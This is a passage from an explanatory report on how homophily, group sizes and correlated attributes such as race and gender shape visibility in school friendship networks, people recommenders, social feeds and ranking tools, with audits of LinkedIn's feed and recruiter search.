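The reversal among Black students would also be a harder test of the model. If race, gender and grade are uncorrelated in a school, the in-degree predicted by the model is a product of one factor per attribute, so girls must be ahead of boys by the same ratio in every racial group. The model can produce a reversal only if the attributes are correlated, and race and gender are seldom strongly correlated across a whole school. Some students may have had preferences about specific combinations, such as Black girls, which separate preferences about race and gender cannot express.

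### Does double disadvantage hurt more than twice as much?

The headline of the press release overstates the research. If it means that two disadvantages together reduce a person's ties by more than the sum of their separate effects, this is true in the model only for some populations. In the first network, minority women lost 24.0 followers, while the separate losses added up to 28.3. The joint loss is smaller than the sum whenever the attributes are uncorrelated, people are homophilic on both, and women and the minority each make up less than half the population.

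When gender and minority status are correlated, minority women can lose more followers than the sum of the two separate losses. In a population of 5 minority women, 20 minority men, 35 majority women and 40 majority men, the separate losses are 13.2 and 4.2 followers, which add up to 17.4. Minority women lose 21.0. Even here, the excess is about a fifth of the sum. The size and direction of the effect depend on the population, so there is no general multiplier for double disadvantage.

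The researchers' own measure, the stochastic difference, is also ill suited to such a claim because it cannot go below −1. In the first network, it is about −0.97 for the minority compared with the majority and −0.47 for women compared with men. These add up to about −1.44, which is already below that limit.

The school data do not support the headline either. Girls had an advantage in nominations overall, so when race and gender are considered separately, Black boys had both disadvantages. Yet they were better connected than Black girls. Being female was not a disadvantage in these schools overall, although the press release attributes the position of Black girls to "the structural disadvantages of being both Black and female". The data suggest instead that Black girls did not share the advantage that other girls had.

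### Ethnic segregation without an ethnic preference

When attributes are correlated, an auditor can also mistake the cause of a pattern. *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* (Eminente, Omodei and Starnini, 2026) simulated a school of 60 students who had no racial preference when choosing friends. The school had roughly 25 Black women, 2 Black men, 5 white women and 28 white men. Students accepted a potential friend of their own gender with probability 0.96 and one of the other gender with probability 0.04, so a Black woman looking for female friends would find mostly other Black women. Only 23% of friendships crossed racial lines, compared with 49% expected by chance.

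Eminente and colleagues call this induced segregation. They measure it with the Coleman index, which compares the share of ties within groups with the share expected if everyone kept the same number of ties but chose partners at random. The index is 0 at the chance level and 1 when all ties stay within groups. It is about 0.53 for race in the simulated school. A researcher who looked only at race would mistake this for a racial preference.

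The formula for the index is simplest when each attribute divides the population in half:

index for ethnicity = (α + β*s*) / (1 + αβ*s*), with *s* = (2*k* − 1)²

Here α is the preference for one's own ethnicity, β is the preference for one's own sex, and *k* is the share of women in one of the two ethnic groups. Both preferences range from −1 to 1, and 0.6 corresponds to the 0.8 and 0.2 in the earlier examples. If α is 0 and β is 0.6, the index is 0 when women make up half of each ethnic group, 0.15 when they make up three quarters of one group, and 0.6 when one group is all women and the other all men. Induced segregation therefore requires both a preference on the second attribute and a correlation between the attributes.

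A segregated network does not always have a visibility gap. The simulated school has as many women as men, so every student has the same expected number of friends. But when the groups differ in size, a correlation between gender and ethnicity can also turn a gender gap in followers into an ethnic one. Suppose a network has 40 women and 60 men who care only about gender, again with preferences of 0.8 and 0.2. Women then expect 44 followers and men 56. If 15 of the 20 minority members are women, the minority averages 47 followers and the majority 52, although nobody has a preference about ethnicity. A table of all four combined groups would reveal this, because minority and majority women would have the same average, as would minority and majority men.

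Eminente and colleagues looked for induced segregation in 139 school classes in England, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, using friendships that students reported in 2011 and 2012. They classified students by sex and by migration background, meaning whether the student or a parent was born abroad. In all 139 classes, a model with both attributes fitted significantly better than one with migration background alone, which mostly confirms that teenagers choose friends by sex. In 74 classes, it also fitted better than a model with sex alone. In the other 65, migration background may have mattered little, or the class may have been too small to tell, since most classes had only 20 to 30 students.

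The researchers then examined the 69 classes in which their model, with one preference per attribute, fitted about as well as a more flexible one. Leaving out sex made students' preference for their own migration background look stronger, and more so where the two attributes were more correlated. The increase reached about 0.2 on the scale from −1 to 1 but was often much smaller, and in most classes it was close to the formula's prediction. In three classes that the researchers picked because their composition should produce a strong effect, it was at most about 0.04. Leaving out migration background hardly changed the estimated preference about sex. In these classes, then, the effect of sex on the apparent preference for migration background seldom accounts for much of the segregation by origin.

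Böller and Kruse (2025), in *Friendship segregation and class composition in schools*, analyzed the same survey more broadly, covering 524 classes in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden and all 42 ordered pairs of seven attributes, including religion, home language and parents' occupations. In 40 of the pairs, students had a larger share of friends from their own group when the two attributes were more closely aligned. The relationship was statistically significant in 25 pairs, and in 14 after a strict correction for multiple testing.

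Alignment with gender had the strongest effect. The share of friends from one's own group was 23 to 42 percentage points higher when group membership was perfectly aligned with gender than when the two were unaligned. Segregation by gender hardly depended on how closely gender aligned with other attributes. This fits the idea of induced segregation, in which a strong preference about gender also separates people by attributes correlated with gender. However, the study is observational, and classes with aligned attributes may differ in other ways.

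Even if students' preferences stayed the same, schools could reduce induced segregation by changing who is in which class. Böller and Kruse simulated classes in which gender was as unrelated as possible to another attribute, such as religion. Their models predicted that the share of same-group friends would fall by 4 to 7 percentage points in the most segregated groups. Eminente and colleagues show that when students have no preference about one attribute, a careful split into two classes can usually remove all the segregation on it, but not the segregation that comes directly from homophily. In their data, a random split worked almost as well as the careful one because the attributes were only moderately correlated.

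They also warn that when students are homophilic on one attribute and heterophilic on the other, splitting them into classes can make every class more segregated while bringing the school's average segregation on an attribute to zero. Some classes have too many ties within groups and others too few, and these differences cancel out in the average. None of the classes they could use to test this combined homophily on one attribute with heterophily on the other, so the effect is so far theoretical. An auditor who averages gaps over many communities could still miss them for the same reason, and can avoid this by looking at each community separately.

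These predictions assume that preferences do not depend on who is in the class. Böller and Kruse cite research by Zhao that contradicts this for some attributes. Ethnicity mattered more in students' choice of friends where ethnic groups also differed in socio-economic status, but alignment between ethnicity and gender had no such effect. Some researchers doubt that people combine attributes by multiplying their effects. In a model by Kroneberg and Lorenz, a match on either attribute can produce a tie. Eminente and colleagues mention a finding by Block and Grund that similarity on one attribute can substitute for similarity on another.

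### From classrooms to platforms

The arithmetic of group sizes and preferences applies to any network, including a platform's follower network, but the American numbers are harder to apply there. They come from teenagers who named their friends in the mid-1990s, and even the European data are from the early 2010s. Classmates also know each other in person, whereas a platform user may see only another user's name and photograph, and some accounts show neither.

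Following someone also differs from friendship in that it takes little effort, is not limited to ten people, and does not require the other person's interest. The preference for older schoolmates may therefore be a better guide to platforms than homophily. If everyone looks up to one group, that group can have the most followers even when it is small. A model in which people simply prefer their own group would not predict this.

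The biggest difference may be how unequal the counts are. The school model predicts that people in the same combined group will have similar numbers of ties. *Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily* points out that in most social networks, a small fraction of people collect a disproportionate number of links. Under preferential attachment, people who already have many links attract new ones faster, so a small early gap between groups can grow. The school model includes neither preferential attachment nor triadic closure.

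An auditor can still use the model as a benchmark. With four combined groups, there are 16 kinds of tie, such as from majority men to minority women. The auditor counts the ties of each kind, estimates one preference matrix for gender and one for ethnicity, and calculates the in-degree the model predicts for each group. If minority women have clearly fewer followers than predicted, separate preferences about gender and ethnicity do not explain their position. The auditor can also change the population table while holding the preferences fixed, to see how much of the gap comes from group sizes and the correlation between gender and ethnicity.

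The preferences estimated in this way partly reflect who meets whom, because the model assumes that everyone meets everyone else. That assumption is roughly true in a class of 22, but it already fails in a whole school. Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues note that students' apparent preference for their own grade partly reflects how often they see each other. On a platform with millions of users, people mostly meet the accounts that search results, feeds and people recommenders show them. If a recommender has rarely suggested minority women to majority men, the model will underestimate majority men's willingness to follow them. To separate preference from exposure, an auditor needs ties that formed before the recommender existed, or logs of which accounts each user was shown and which of those they followed.

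## What recommendation algorithms add to existing inequality

A people recommender bases its suggestions on users' existing ties, so it starts with whatever inequality group sizes and preferences have produced. If it rarely suggests minority women, part of their underrepresentation would exist without the algorithm, and the auditor has to work out how much.

### Separating the algorithm from the network

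Suppose minority women are 5% of a platform's users, receive 4% of all follows and make up 2% of the accounts that the platform suggests. Their share of the suggestions is 0.4 times their share of the users. The network accounts for a factor of 0.8 (4/5) and the algorithm for a factor of 0.5 (2/4). The second factor is the algorithm's amplification:

amplification of *g* = *g*'s share of visibility with the algorithm / *g*'s share without it

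A value below 1 means that the algorithm makes the group less visible than it already was in the network. An auditor who compares the group's share of suggestions only with its share of the population gets 0.4 and wrongly attributes the network's effect to the algorithm as well.

Few auditors have data from before a recommender existed. Those who don't can compare its output with a baseline, which is what users would see under a simpler rule, such as random suggestions or a feed with the newest posts first. A platform can test the baseline on some of its users, while outsiders usually have to simulate it. Neither rule is perfectly neutral. A chronological feed, for example, favours people who post often, and if it contains only posts from followed accounts, it carries over existing inequality in follower counts.

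Measuring only one round of suggestions may also understate the effect, because accepted suggestions become ties that the algorithm uses to choose later suggestions. An auditor can simulate many rounds, but the baseline has to run for just as long, since the gap might have grown anyway. Stoica (2023), in *Diagnosing Algorithmic Inequality in Social Networks*, recommends models of network growth for the baseline, because they predict what the network would look like without the algorithm.

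### How shared contacts carry homophily forward

Many algorithms that recommend people to connect with suggest friends of friends. Suppose 20% of a network's users belong to an ethnic minority, and each user follows someone they meet with probability 0.8 if that person is in their own group and 0.2 otherwise. If everyone meets everyone, the minority receives 10.5% of all follows.

The platform could instead choose each suggestion by taking two random steps, from the user to someone they follow and then to someone that person follows. Majority users mostly follow other majority users, who do the same, so only 8.5% of the accounts suggested to them belong to the minority, compared with 28% of those suggested to minority users. If users accept suggestions with the same preferences as before, the minority receives 8.7% of the new follows. Random suggestions would have kept its share at 10.5%,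 so the amplification is 0.82.

The algorithm does not use ethnicity, but each of the two steps follows ties shaped by homophily, and users apply their preferences again when they decide whether to accept a recommendation. Popularity also matters, because more two-step paths lead to an account with many followers.

### Instagram before its suggested accounts

In 2018, Stoica and colleagues at Columbia University published a before-and-after comparison using Instagram. They had scraped data on about 550,000 users in 2014, before the platform introduced automated suggestions, and linked users through likes and comments. They then calculated whom two common algorithms, the two-step random walk and the Adamic–Adar index, would have suggested. The Adamic–Adar index counts two users' shared contacts but gives less weight to those with many connections. *How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate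 Against Women* (Martineau, 2018) reports the results.

| Accounts | Women's share |
|---|---|
| All accounts in the sample | 54% |
| Connected to at least 10 others | 48% |
| Recommended to at least 10 others, Adamic–Adar | 36% |
| Recommended to at least 10 others, random walk | 30% |

Martineau describes the last three figures as percentages of women, but they are more likely to be women's shares of the accounts that reached the threshold, because the figure for women in the original network and the corresponding 52% for men add up to 100%. If so, the amplification for women at this threshold was 0.75 with Adamic–Adar and 0.63 with the random walk.

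The drop was larger among the top accounts. Women made up only 26% to 28% of the 0.1% of accounts that the algorithms recommended most. Their share of the top 0.1% before recommendation is less clear. Martineau reports 54% and NYU Journalism Projects' *How algorithms pick winners and losers* reports 52%, but Stoica's own slides show women's representation getting steadily worse among more popular accounts.

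Women were the majority on Instagram, so group size alone would have put them ahead. The researchers attribute men's lead to unequal homophily. Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on men's photos as on women's, while women favoured other women by a factor of only 1.1.

They also proved that in a growing network with a minority, homophily and preferential attachment, the minority's share of ties settles below its share of accounts, and settles lower still when some ties come from a two-step random walk. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018) explains the model. Each newcomer picks an account at random or copies an existing tie, which favours popular accounts. Newcomers always accept accounts from their own group but accept those from the other group only with some fixed probability.

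The gap also widens among accounts with more ties. In each group, the proportion of accounts with at least *x* ties falls roughly as *x* to the power −(β − 1), so a higher β means fewer highly connected accounts. Without the recommender, β is above 3 for the minority and below 3 for the majority, and the recommender pushes the two values further apart. If they were 3.2 and 2.8, for example, the ratio of minority to majority accounts with at least *x* ties would shrink by a factor of 2.5 with every tenfold increase in *x*. At 3.4 and 2.6, it would shrink by a factor of 6.3. Comparing only group averages can miss most of this widening, so an audit should also report each group's share of the most visible accounts.

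One reader of The Morning Paper objected that men's photos might have been better. That could explain part of the original gap, and the before-and-after comparison does not fully settle whether it does, because an algorithm can magnify a difference in quality as easily as a difference in preference. The study also examined only the suggestions, not whether users would have accepted them.

### PageRank and Who-to-Follow

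Later studies varied the network systematically. *The Effect of Homophily on Disparate Visibility of Minorities* (Fabbri, Bonchi and colleagues, 2020) studied people recommenders in networks with two groups and found that homophily can reduce the minority's visibility. *Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (Espín-Noboa, Wagner and colleagues, 2021) examined PageRank, which ranks an account highly if highly ranked accounts link to it, and Who-to-Follow, Twitter's method of suggesting accounts.

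They generated networks of 2,000 accounts in which the chance that *i* follows *j* is proportional to

*h*(*i*, *j*) × (in-degree of *j*)

where *h* is the preference of *i*'s group for *j*'s group. They varied the minority's size from 10% to 50% and each group's preference for its own members from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is neutral, and generated ten networks for each combination. For every network, they compared the minority's share of the top 5%, top 10% and so on with its share of all accounts, and called the ranking fair if the average difference was within 5 percentage points.

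Both algorithms tended to under-represent minorities when the majority was homophilic, meaning that its members preferred connecting to each other, and to over-represent them when the majority preferred connecting to the minority. With a 10% minority, PageRank under-represented it if the majority's homophily was at least 0.7 and at least as strong as the minority's. A minority that was under-represented in the top 5% of the ranking usually remained so until about the top 80%. Homophily caused these gaps between groups. Preferential attachment by itself made the scores moderately unequal between individuals but left the groups fairly represented.

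Espín-Noboa and colleagues describe the algorithms as reducing, replicating or amplifying minorities' representation relative to their share of the population. But when the majority is homophilic, minorities would also be under-represented in a simple ranking by follower count. The study therefore shows when PageRank and Who-to-Follow rankings are unequal, but not how much of that inequality the algorithms added. An auditor could measure this by comparing each algorithm's ranking with a ranking of the same network by follower count.

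The paper also suggests that minorities could rise without changes to the algorithm by becoming even more homophilic when the majority is homophilic. This is a lot to ask of people who may want contacts in the majority, and the researchers acknowledge that such strategies will not work everywhere.

### When users accept the suggestions

*Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (Fabbri, Croci and colleagues, 2022) simulated the feedback loop over many rounds. A minority that was homophilic enough gained disproportionate exposure from every recommender tested, while a minority that preferred the majority lost exposure. The minority's homophily affected how quickly the gap grew, and the minority's relative size affected how large the effect was.

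Inequality between individuals grew in both groups, regardless of their homophily. A minority group can therefore gain on average while most of the benefit goes to members who were already popular.

*Link recommendations* (2022), a study of five people recommenders, also found that algorithms favoured accounts with high in-degree. Minorities could lose visibility, especially when each group preferred connecting with the other. This may still be compatible with the finding that a heterophilic majority puts minorities near the top, because a minority that starts out over-represented can lose visibility over several rounds and remain over-represented at the end.

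### What should happen to a combined group

All of these studies of people recommenders divided users by one attribute at a time. Espín-Noboa and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot capture intersections such as being both poor and a person of colour. The argument below is inferred from the mechanisms rather than observed on any platform.

If gender and ethnicity are uncorrelated and people have separate preferences about each, the two disadvantages still multiply after two-step suggestions. In the earlier network of 8 minority women, 12 minority men, 32 majority women and 48 majority men, minority women had 37% as many followers as majority men. With the same preferences of 0.8 and 0.2 on each attribute, they would gain only 29% as many new followers from the recommender. An auditor could predict the 29% by multiplying the ratio for gender by the ratio for ethnicity.

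Correlated attributes can hide the harm. The next table uses the population in which 45 of every 100 people are women, 45 belong to the minority, and only 5 are both. It shows new followers per person, scaled so that the average person has 100 in each column.

| Group | People | Random suggestions | Two-step suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority women | 5 | 58 | 25 |
| Minority men | 40 | 107 | 114 |
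| Majority women | 40 | 107 | 114 |
| Majority men | 15 | 79 | 52 |
| All women | 45 | 101 | 104 |
| All men | 55 | 99 | 97 |

The recommender cuts minority women's share of new followers by more than half, an amplification of 0.44. Most two-step paths stay inside the two large groups, minority men and majority women. An auditor who tested gender and ethnicity separately would conclude that the algorithm helps both women and the minority a little, because it slightly increases women's lead over men and the minority's lead over the majority, with identical figures for each.

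Repeated rounds should widen this gap as long as preferences stay the same. A very homophilic combined group might escape it, as homophilic minorities did in simulations by Fabbri, Croci and colleagues. But if there are only five minority women, following one another gives each of them at most four more followers. We also can't infer from these models how users respond to minority women as a distinct group.

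### Seven feeds and two networks

Unlike people recommenders, which suggest new ties, feeds distribute posts. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (Morini, Pansanella and colleagues, July 2026) uses a simulation that varies both the feed and the network to separate their effects. A thousand simulated users spent 60 days on a platform resembling X or Bluesky. When active, they published a post 30% of the time, commented 50%, and reacted or shared 20%. To comment or react, a user received a feed of ten posts from the previous 72 hours and picked one at random.

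The researchers tried seven ways of choosing those ten posts, four that drew on everybody's posts and three that gave priority to followed accounts. They ran each feed ten times on a network with hubs, in which a few users have very many connections, and ten times on a random network of similar density, in which most users have about the same number. The table leaves out the feed based on similarity between posts because its results were almost identical to those of the feed based on similar users. The coverage figures are for the network with hubs.

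| Feed | Posts shown | Creators shown | Gini between creators, hubs | Gini between creators, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest, from everyone | 38% | 100% | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Most reactions, from everyone | 2% | 51% | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Liked by similar users | 99.7% | 100% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Newest, with priority for followed accounts | 93% | 100% | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Most reactions, with priority for followed accounts | 74% | 100% | 0.72 | 0.43 |
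| Weighted mix of signals | 98% | 100% | 0.42 | 0.26 |

When the feed ranked everyone's posts by reactions, about half the creators were invisible. A post's reactions in its first ten hours almost perfectly predicted its later exposure (rank correlation 0.98). Users reacted at random, so the successful posts were no better than the others. They happened to get more reactions early, and the ranking then kept giving them more exposure.

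Prioritising followed accounts changed who benefited from ranking by reactions. With that priority in place, ranking posts by reactions instead of chronologically raised the Gini index by 0.39 in the network with hubs, but by only 0.19 in the random network. The extra visibility went mainly to creators with many connections. When the feed drew on everyone's posts, ranking by reactions produced about as much inequality but did not clearly favour well-connected creators. An auditor who compared only the Gini indices, 0.72 and 0.73, would miss this difference.

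This could be the study's most important result for combined groups, although the simulation has no demographic groups and no homophily. If homophily has left minority women with few followers, a feed that ranks followed accounts' posts by popularity should widen the gap between them and other users, and a chronological feed should widen it less. The feed that ranks everyone's posts by popularity should give small groups very erratic averages without systematically harming them, as long as reactions are random. On a real platform, reactions are not random, because accounts with more followers can expect more early reactions.

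Morini and colleagues also warn against taking the even results for the similar-users feed as evidence about real platforms. Such feeds often favour popular items when real users react mostly to a few of them. The simulated users also paid equal attention to all ten posts, unlike real users.

### What the average user hides

Systems that recommend books, games or jobs raise a different problem. If they learn mainly from the majority's behaviour, they may serve everybody else badly. Ling and Ziani analyse a platform that serves one user per round. It recommends *K* of *n* items and observes how much the user values each one.

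A platform that ignores everything about the user who has just arrived cannot fit its choice to that user's tastes, so on average it can do no better than the list that is best for the whole population. If at least one group would be better off with a different list, the platform loses some value in every round compared with one that knows users' groups. More data will help it find the best single list but will never remove this loss.

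In the simplest version of the example, two thirds of users value only item A, one third value only item B, and the platform recommends one item at a time. A platform that ignores groups does best by always showing A, which satisfies two thirds of users, while a platform that knows each user's group can satisfy everyone. Ignoring groups therefore loses a third of the maximum value per round. In about 33,000 of every 100,000 visits, the user sees an item they don't value, and all of those users are in the smaller group.

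This definition of a group-blind platform is strict because it excludes the user's history as well as their demographics. Most real recommenders use history, which can reveal a user's taste for B without revealing their group. The result therefore applies most directly to new users and visitors who have not logged in.

For the same reason, knowing one attribute may not be enough. The invented platform has 350 majority women and 50 minority women. If it has data only on gender, and the two groups want different items, it will show all women the item that majority women want. It then loses an eighth of the possible value from women's visits, and the whole loss falls on minority women.

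### Learning about each combination separately

The obvious remedy is to learn separately about each intersection, Ling and Ziani's term for a full combination of group memberships. They use the upper confidence bound method, which scores each item by its average rating so far plus a bonus for items that the system has seldom tried. The bonus makes the system explore at first and shrinks as ratings accumulate. For an intersection that makes up a share α of users, they prove that the total loss after *T* rounds is at most

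*V* × [4√(2*nK*α*T* ln 2*T*) + 2*nK*]

where *V* is the highest value an item can have. The group makes α*T* visits, so the average loss per visit shrinks towards zero, mainly in proportion to 1/√(α*T*). Small groups wait longer. Apart from the second term, this limit on the average loss is three times as high for minority women, at 5% of users, as for majority men, at 45%. It is only an upper limit, so the true difference may be smaller. The number of possible intersections also doubles with every group the platform adds, and each one needs its own learning period.

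Ling and Ziani therefore tested two methods that pool data by group. For someone who belongs to two groups, the system bases its recommendations on what it has learned about either group or about all users. Inner-Outer UCB chooses the most promising group and shows that group's entire list, while Group-Item UCB can combine items that different groups like. The two methods are identical when the system recommends one item at a time.

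Pooling data by group can permanently fail people who belong to more than one group. In Ling and Ziani's counterexample, 80% of users belong only to group A and value item *x* at 1. Another 10% belong only to group B and value item *y* at 0.6. The remaining 10% belong to both groups and value *x* at 0 and *y* at 0.5. Most of the data on group A comes from users who belong only to A, so the system's estimate for *x* in that group stays at about 0.89 or higher, above any estimate it could reach for *y*. The system therefore almost always shows *x* to the users in both groups, who get nothing from it.

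The two methods gave opposite results on data from two websites. The groups were 8 book clubs on Goodreads and 9 game themes on BoardGameGeek, not demographic groups. The table gives the average total loss for intersections with 15 items to choose from. The Goodreads runs lasted 200,000 rounds and the BoardGameGeek runs 10 million, so only figures within a column are comparable.

| Method | Goodreads, 1 item | Goodreads, 5 items | BoardGameGeek, 1 item | BoardGameGeek, 5 items |
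|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore groups | 728 | 2,250 | 89,000 | 212,800 |
| Learn each intersection separately | 514 | 615 | 36,900 | 33,900 |
| Inner-Outer UCB | 44 | 1,097 | 61,100 | 80,000 |
| Group-Item UCB | 44 | 13 | 61,100 | 74,200 |

On Goodreads, Group-Item UCB performed best by a wide margin. Inner-Outer UCB did worse than separate learning with five recommendations, probably because it had to take the whole list from one group. On BoardGameGeek, separate learning performed best throughout. With 72 games and one recommendation, pooling did slightly worse than even ignoring groups.

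These outcomes partly reflect how the experiments were designed. Goodreads does not provide enough ratings by club membership, so Ling and Ziani assumed that people in several clubs have the average of those clubs' tastes, which leaves little to gain from separate learning. For BoardGameGeek, they took each intersection's own average ratings as its true tastes and removed the games that nearly everybody liked, which favours separate learning. An intersection's taste for a game could be based on a single rating, so some differences between small intersections are probably noise that the simulation treated as real. The BoardGameGeek runs were also 50 times as long, which gave separate learners more time to catch up.

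Choosing between pooled and separate estimates is like choosing between a shrunken estimate for a small group and its observed average. Pooling works only when a combined group's tastes follow from its separate attributes. Ling and Ziani suggest, as future work, a system that starts with pooled estimates and switches to separate ones once it has enough data on an intersection. A platform with only 50 minority women might take a long time to collect that much data, and until then its recommendations to them would be based on the assumption that they are like other women or other members of the minority.

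## Audits of real platforms and rankings that tested combinations of attributes

In November 2025, women on LinkedIn began presenting themselves as men to see whether their posts would reach more people. The idea grew out of an earlier test by the entrepreneurs Cindy Gallop and Jane Evans, who asked two men to publish the same content at the same time as they did. Rosseinsky's *Do women really need to pretend they are men on LinkedIn* reports that the men's posts had much higher reach, although the women had more than 154,000 followers combined and the men about 9,400. Telford's *Why women on LinkedIn are masquerading as men* reports that Gallop's post reached about 800 people, less than 1% of her followers.

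The table lists some of the tests that followed, taken from those two articles and Hinchliffe's *Does white men's content get seen by more people on LinkedIn?* (2025).

| User | What she changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Megan Cornish | Gender, and the wording of her profile and posts, for a week | Impressions roughly quadrupled |
| Lucy Ferguson | Name, for 24 hours | Impressions up 818% on the previous seven days |
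| Rosie Taylor | Gender setting only | People reached up 220% |
| Felice Ayling | Gender setting only, for about three months | Impressions more than doubled |
| Rachel Maron | Pronouns, then gender setting | From under 150 impressions to 30,717 for the same content |
| Cass Cooper | Gender and, in one account, race | Reach fell |

Telford also looked through hundreds of posts and comments and found both women and men who had tried a switch and seen no meaningful change.

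Cooper, who is Black, suspected that white women's results would not hold for everyone. The reports disagree about what she did. In Telford's account, she presented herself as a white man, which drastically reduced her reach within a day, and as a Black man, which reduced it even more. Rosseinsky and Hinchliffe mention only that she changed her gender, presenting herself as a Black man. All three say her reach fell as a Black man, but none gives a figure.

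If Telford's version is right, Cooper reached more people as a Black woman than as a white man. That contradicts the idea that the feed favours white men, and it does not fit a double disadvantage for Black women. Changing a profile might reduce reach whatever the new identity, perhaps because followers no longer recognise the person. Or a day may be too short to support any conclusion.

### What the tests and LinkedIn's reply leave open

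Some of these users changed several things at once. Cornish had ChatGPT rewrite her profile and old posts in a more "male" style, so her gain may have come from the wording. Cornish, Gallop and Nicole Ratcliffe, another participant, had all noticed a drop in their reach beforehand, and people who act after a bad spell often see a recovery anyway. A user whose reach jumps is also more likely to post about it than one whose reach stays flat.

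Chance alone can produce large jumps. Suppose a user's reach varies with a standard deviation of 1 on the natural logarithmic scale, so that about two thirds of periods fall between 0.37 and 2.7 times the typical figure. Without changing anything, one user in five would see a rise of at least 220% between two periods, and one in 17 would see at least 818%. Falls by the same factors would be just as common, so chance would be enough to explain Cooper's result too.

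LinkedIn replied on November 20, 2025, with a blog post, listed as *Putting members first* in RecurPost's *What LinkedIn has published about how the feed ranks posts*. Sakshi Jain, the company's head of responsible AI, wrote in the post that LinkedIn's systems do not use age, race or gender as a signal to determine a post's visibility. According to Social Media Today, she added that LinkedIn's teams had tested several of the members' comparisons and found that distribution "was not influenced by gender, pronouns, or any other demographic information". The company also checks whether its ranking systematically places one group below another, and whether women see more irrelevant posts than men.

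Taylor and Ayling changed only a setting, so if Jain is right, the gains they reported had some other cause. But a ranking can favour men without using gender, just as GM's seniority rule used only dates of hire. LinkedIn says it does use people's position, industry, network and activity, all of which differ between men and women. ByteByteGo (2026) describes a newer LinkedIn ranking model that uses information about the author and the post's text and engagement counts, any of which could stand in for gender or race. Mathrubhumi quotes a user named Frithiofsson, who doubts that any line of code demotes women but thinks bias can enter through data, feedback loops and norms about how a professional sounds. Social Media Today points out that viewers may also react more to men's posts, which the algorithm would then spread further.

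LinkedIn's own fairness framework, which Jain co-wrote with Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, distinguishes equal treatment by the AI from expectations about whether the product is equitable. Jain's statement about signals concerns equal treatment. The internal checks come closer to addressing whether the product is equitable, but the invented platform in the cancellation example would have passed a check that compared women with men and, separately, one race with another.

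Net Influencer reports that LinkedIn announced on March 12, 2026 a new feed ranking system built on large language models, so repeating the 2025 tests would now test a different system. LinkedIn says the update also includes improved models for auditing fairness, according to Social Media Today.

### An experiment with two attributes

A proper test of how race and gender combine needs four identities: a Black woman, a Black man, a white woman and a white man. Cooper tried at most three.

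1. Set up many accounts with similar job histories and networks, and draw lots to give each one a name and photograph that signal one of the four identities.
2. Set the gender field on each profile by a separate draw, so that half the accounts with women's names and photographs have the field set to "male". If the field affects reach by itself, LinkedIn's denial is wrong.
3. Write a pool of posts and assign them to accounts at random, so that no identity gets better material.
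4. Record the impressions each post receives in its first minutes, before many people have reacted, and then the number of reactions per impression.
5. Compare all four groups on a ratio scale, and calculate the interaction from the same figures.

The fourth step helps separate the algorithm's effect from the audience's. If posts by Black men start with fewer impressions, the ranking is probably the cause. If they start with as many impressions as other posts but get fewer reactions per impression, viewers are responding differently, and the ranking may then magnify the difference.

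If accounts vary as much as in the calculation above, an audit with 80% power would need about 250 accounts to detect a 30% penalty for women and about 1,000 to detect an interaction of the same size. An audit that uses volunteers' existing accounts would also need a control group that switches to a different name and photograph of the same race and gender, to measure how much switching itself changes reach.

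Outsiders would struggle to run this test. Economists have built networks for more than 400 fictitious LinkedIn profiles, with AI-generated photographs as the only signal of race, but other researchers have found that the site's spam detection and identity checks hinder such tests. LinkedIn could run part of the test without fake accounts by changing the author's name, photograph and pronouns on real posts and having its ranking model score them again. That would show whether identity directly affects the score, but it would miss any disadvantage that arises through the author's network.

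### Observing live rankings: LinkedIn's recruiter search

LinkedIn's search tool for recruiters is easier to audit than the feed, because anyone with a subscription can get a ranked list. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues report what they believe is the first independent audit of the tool. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they ran 78 different searches from New York and collected rankings of around 26,000 candidates. Forty searches used a job title such as "civil engineer", and 38 used detailed requirements based on real job advertisements. They used the cheaper version of the tool, at $170 a month, which hides anyone more than three steps away in the account holder's network.

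Behzad and colleagues mainly use the logarithm of skew at *k*, which compares each gender's share of the top *k* results with its share of all the candidates found. Zero means parity. LinkedIn's engineers had reported an average of −0.011 in the top 100 for the worse-off gender in each search, or about 99% of its proportionate share. Behzad and colleagues found a much larger shortfall, averaging −0.213 in the top 100 (81% of a proportionate share) and −0.360 in the top 25 (70%). Women were usually the worse-off gender.

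These figures overstate the problem. The measure uses the result for whichever gender did worse in each search, so it would be negative on average even if the order were random. The statistical test compares the results with LinkedIn's −0.011 rather than with a random order. The researchers did calculate a random baseline for simpler measures, and it suggests a smaller disadvantage. Women's share of the top 25 was 4.3 percentage points below their overall share in the job-title searches and 4.6 points below it in the detailed ones. In a random order it would have been 2.7 points below, presumably because some places go to people whose gender is unknown. The ranking therefore lowered women's share of the top 25 by a little under 2 percentage points, or about half a place, which still matters at the top of the list because recruiters may not read to the end.

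The gap almost disappeared by about the 75th place, which the researchers take as a sign that LinkedIn adjusts its rankings by gender. However, the make-up of any list approaches that of the whole pool near the end, and six of their eight most complete searches had fewer than 170 candidates. They also found that, over the following days, women dropped out of the top 25 at a rate about 7 percentage points higher than men's.

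The audit found no consistent pattern by race, but its race labels were poor. The researchers had to guess race from names, using software that agreed with human labellers on only 65.5% of a test sample. Merging everyone into "white" and "other" raised agreement to 72%. They analysed race and gender separately, never in combination, so the half-place that women lost could have come evenly from all women or entirely from Black women.

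LinkedIn is better placed to find out because, although only about 6% of its American members have stated their race, it has developed a way to combine those answers with probabilities based on names and locations. Fixing a combined gap could be harder than finding one. Behzad and colleagues note that the re-ranking method LinkedIn adopted is guaranteed to keep every group close to its target only if there are at most three groups, and combining two genders with two racial categories already produces four.

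### Observing live rankings: TaskRabbit and Fiverr

In *Bias in Online Freelance Marketplaces*, Hannák, Wagner and colleagues looked at race and gender together. They collected about 13,500 worker profiles, 3,707 from TaskRabbit, where people hire help with jobs such as moving and cleaning, and the rest from Fiverr, which sells small online tasks. They paid people to judge each worker's race and gender from a photograph. The data date from December 2015, according to BloombergQuint's *Studies Show Racial and Gender Discrimination Throughout the Gig Economy*.

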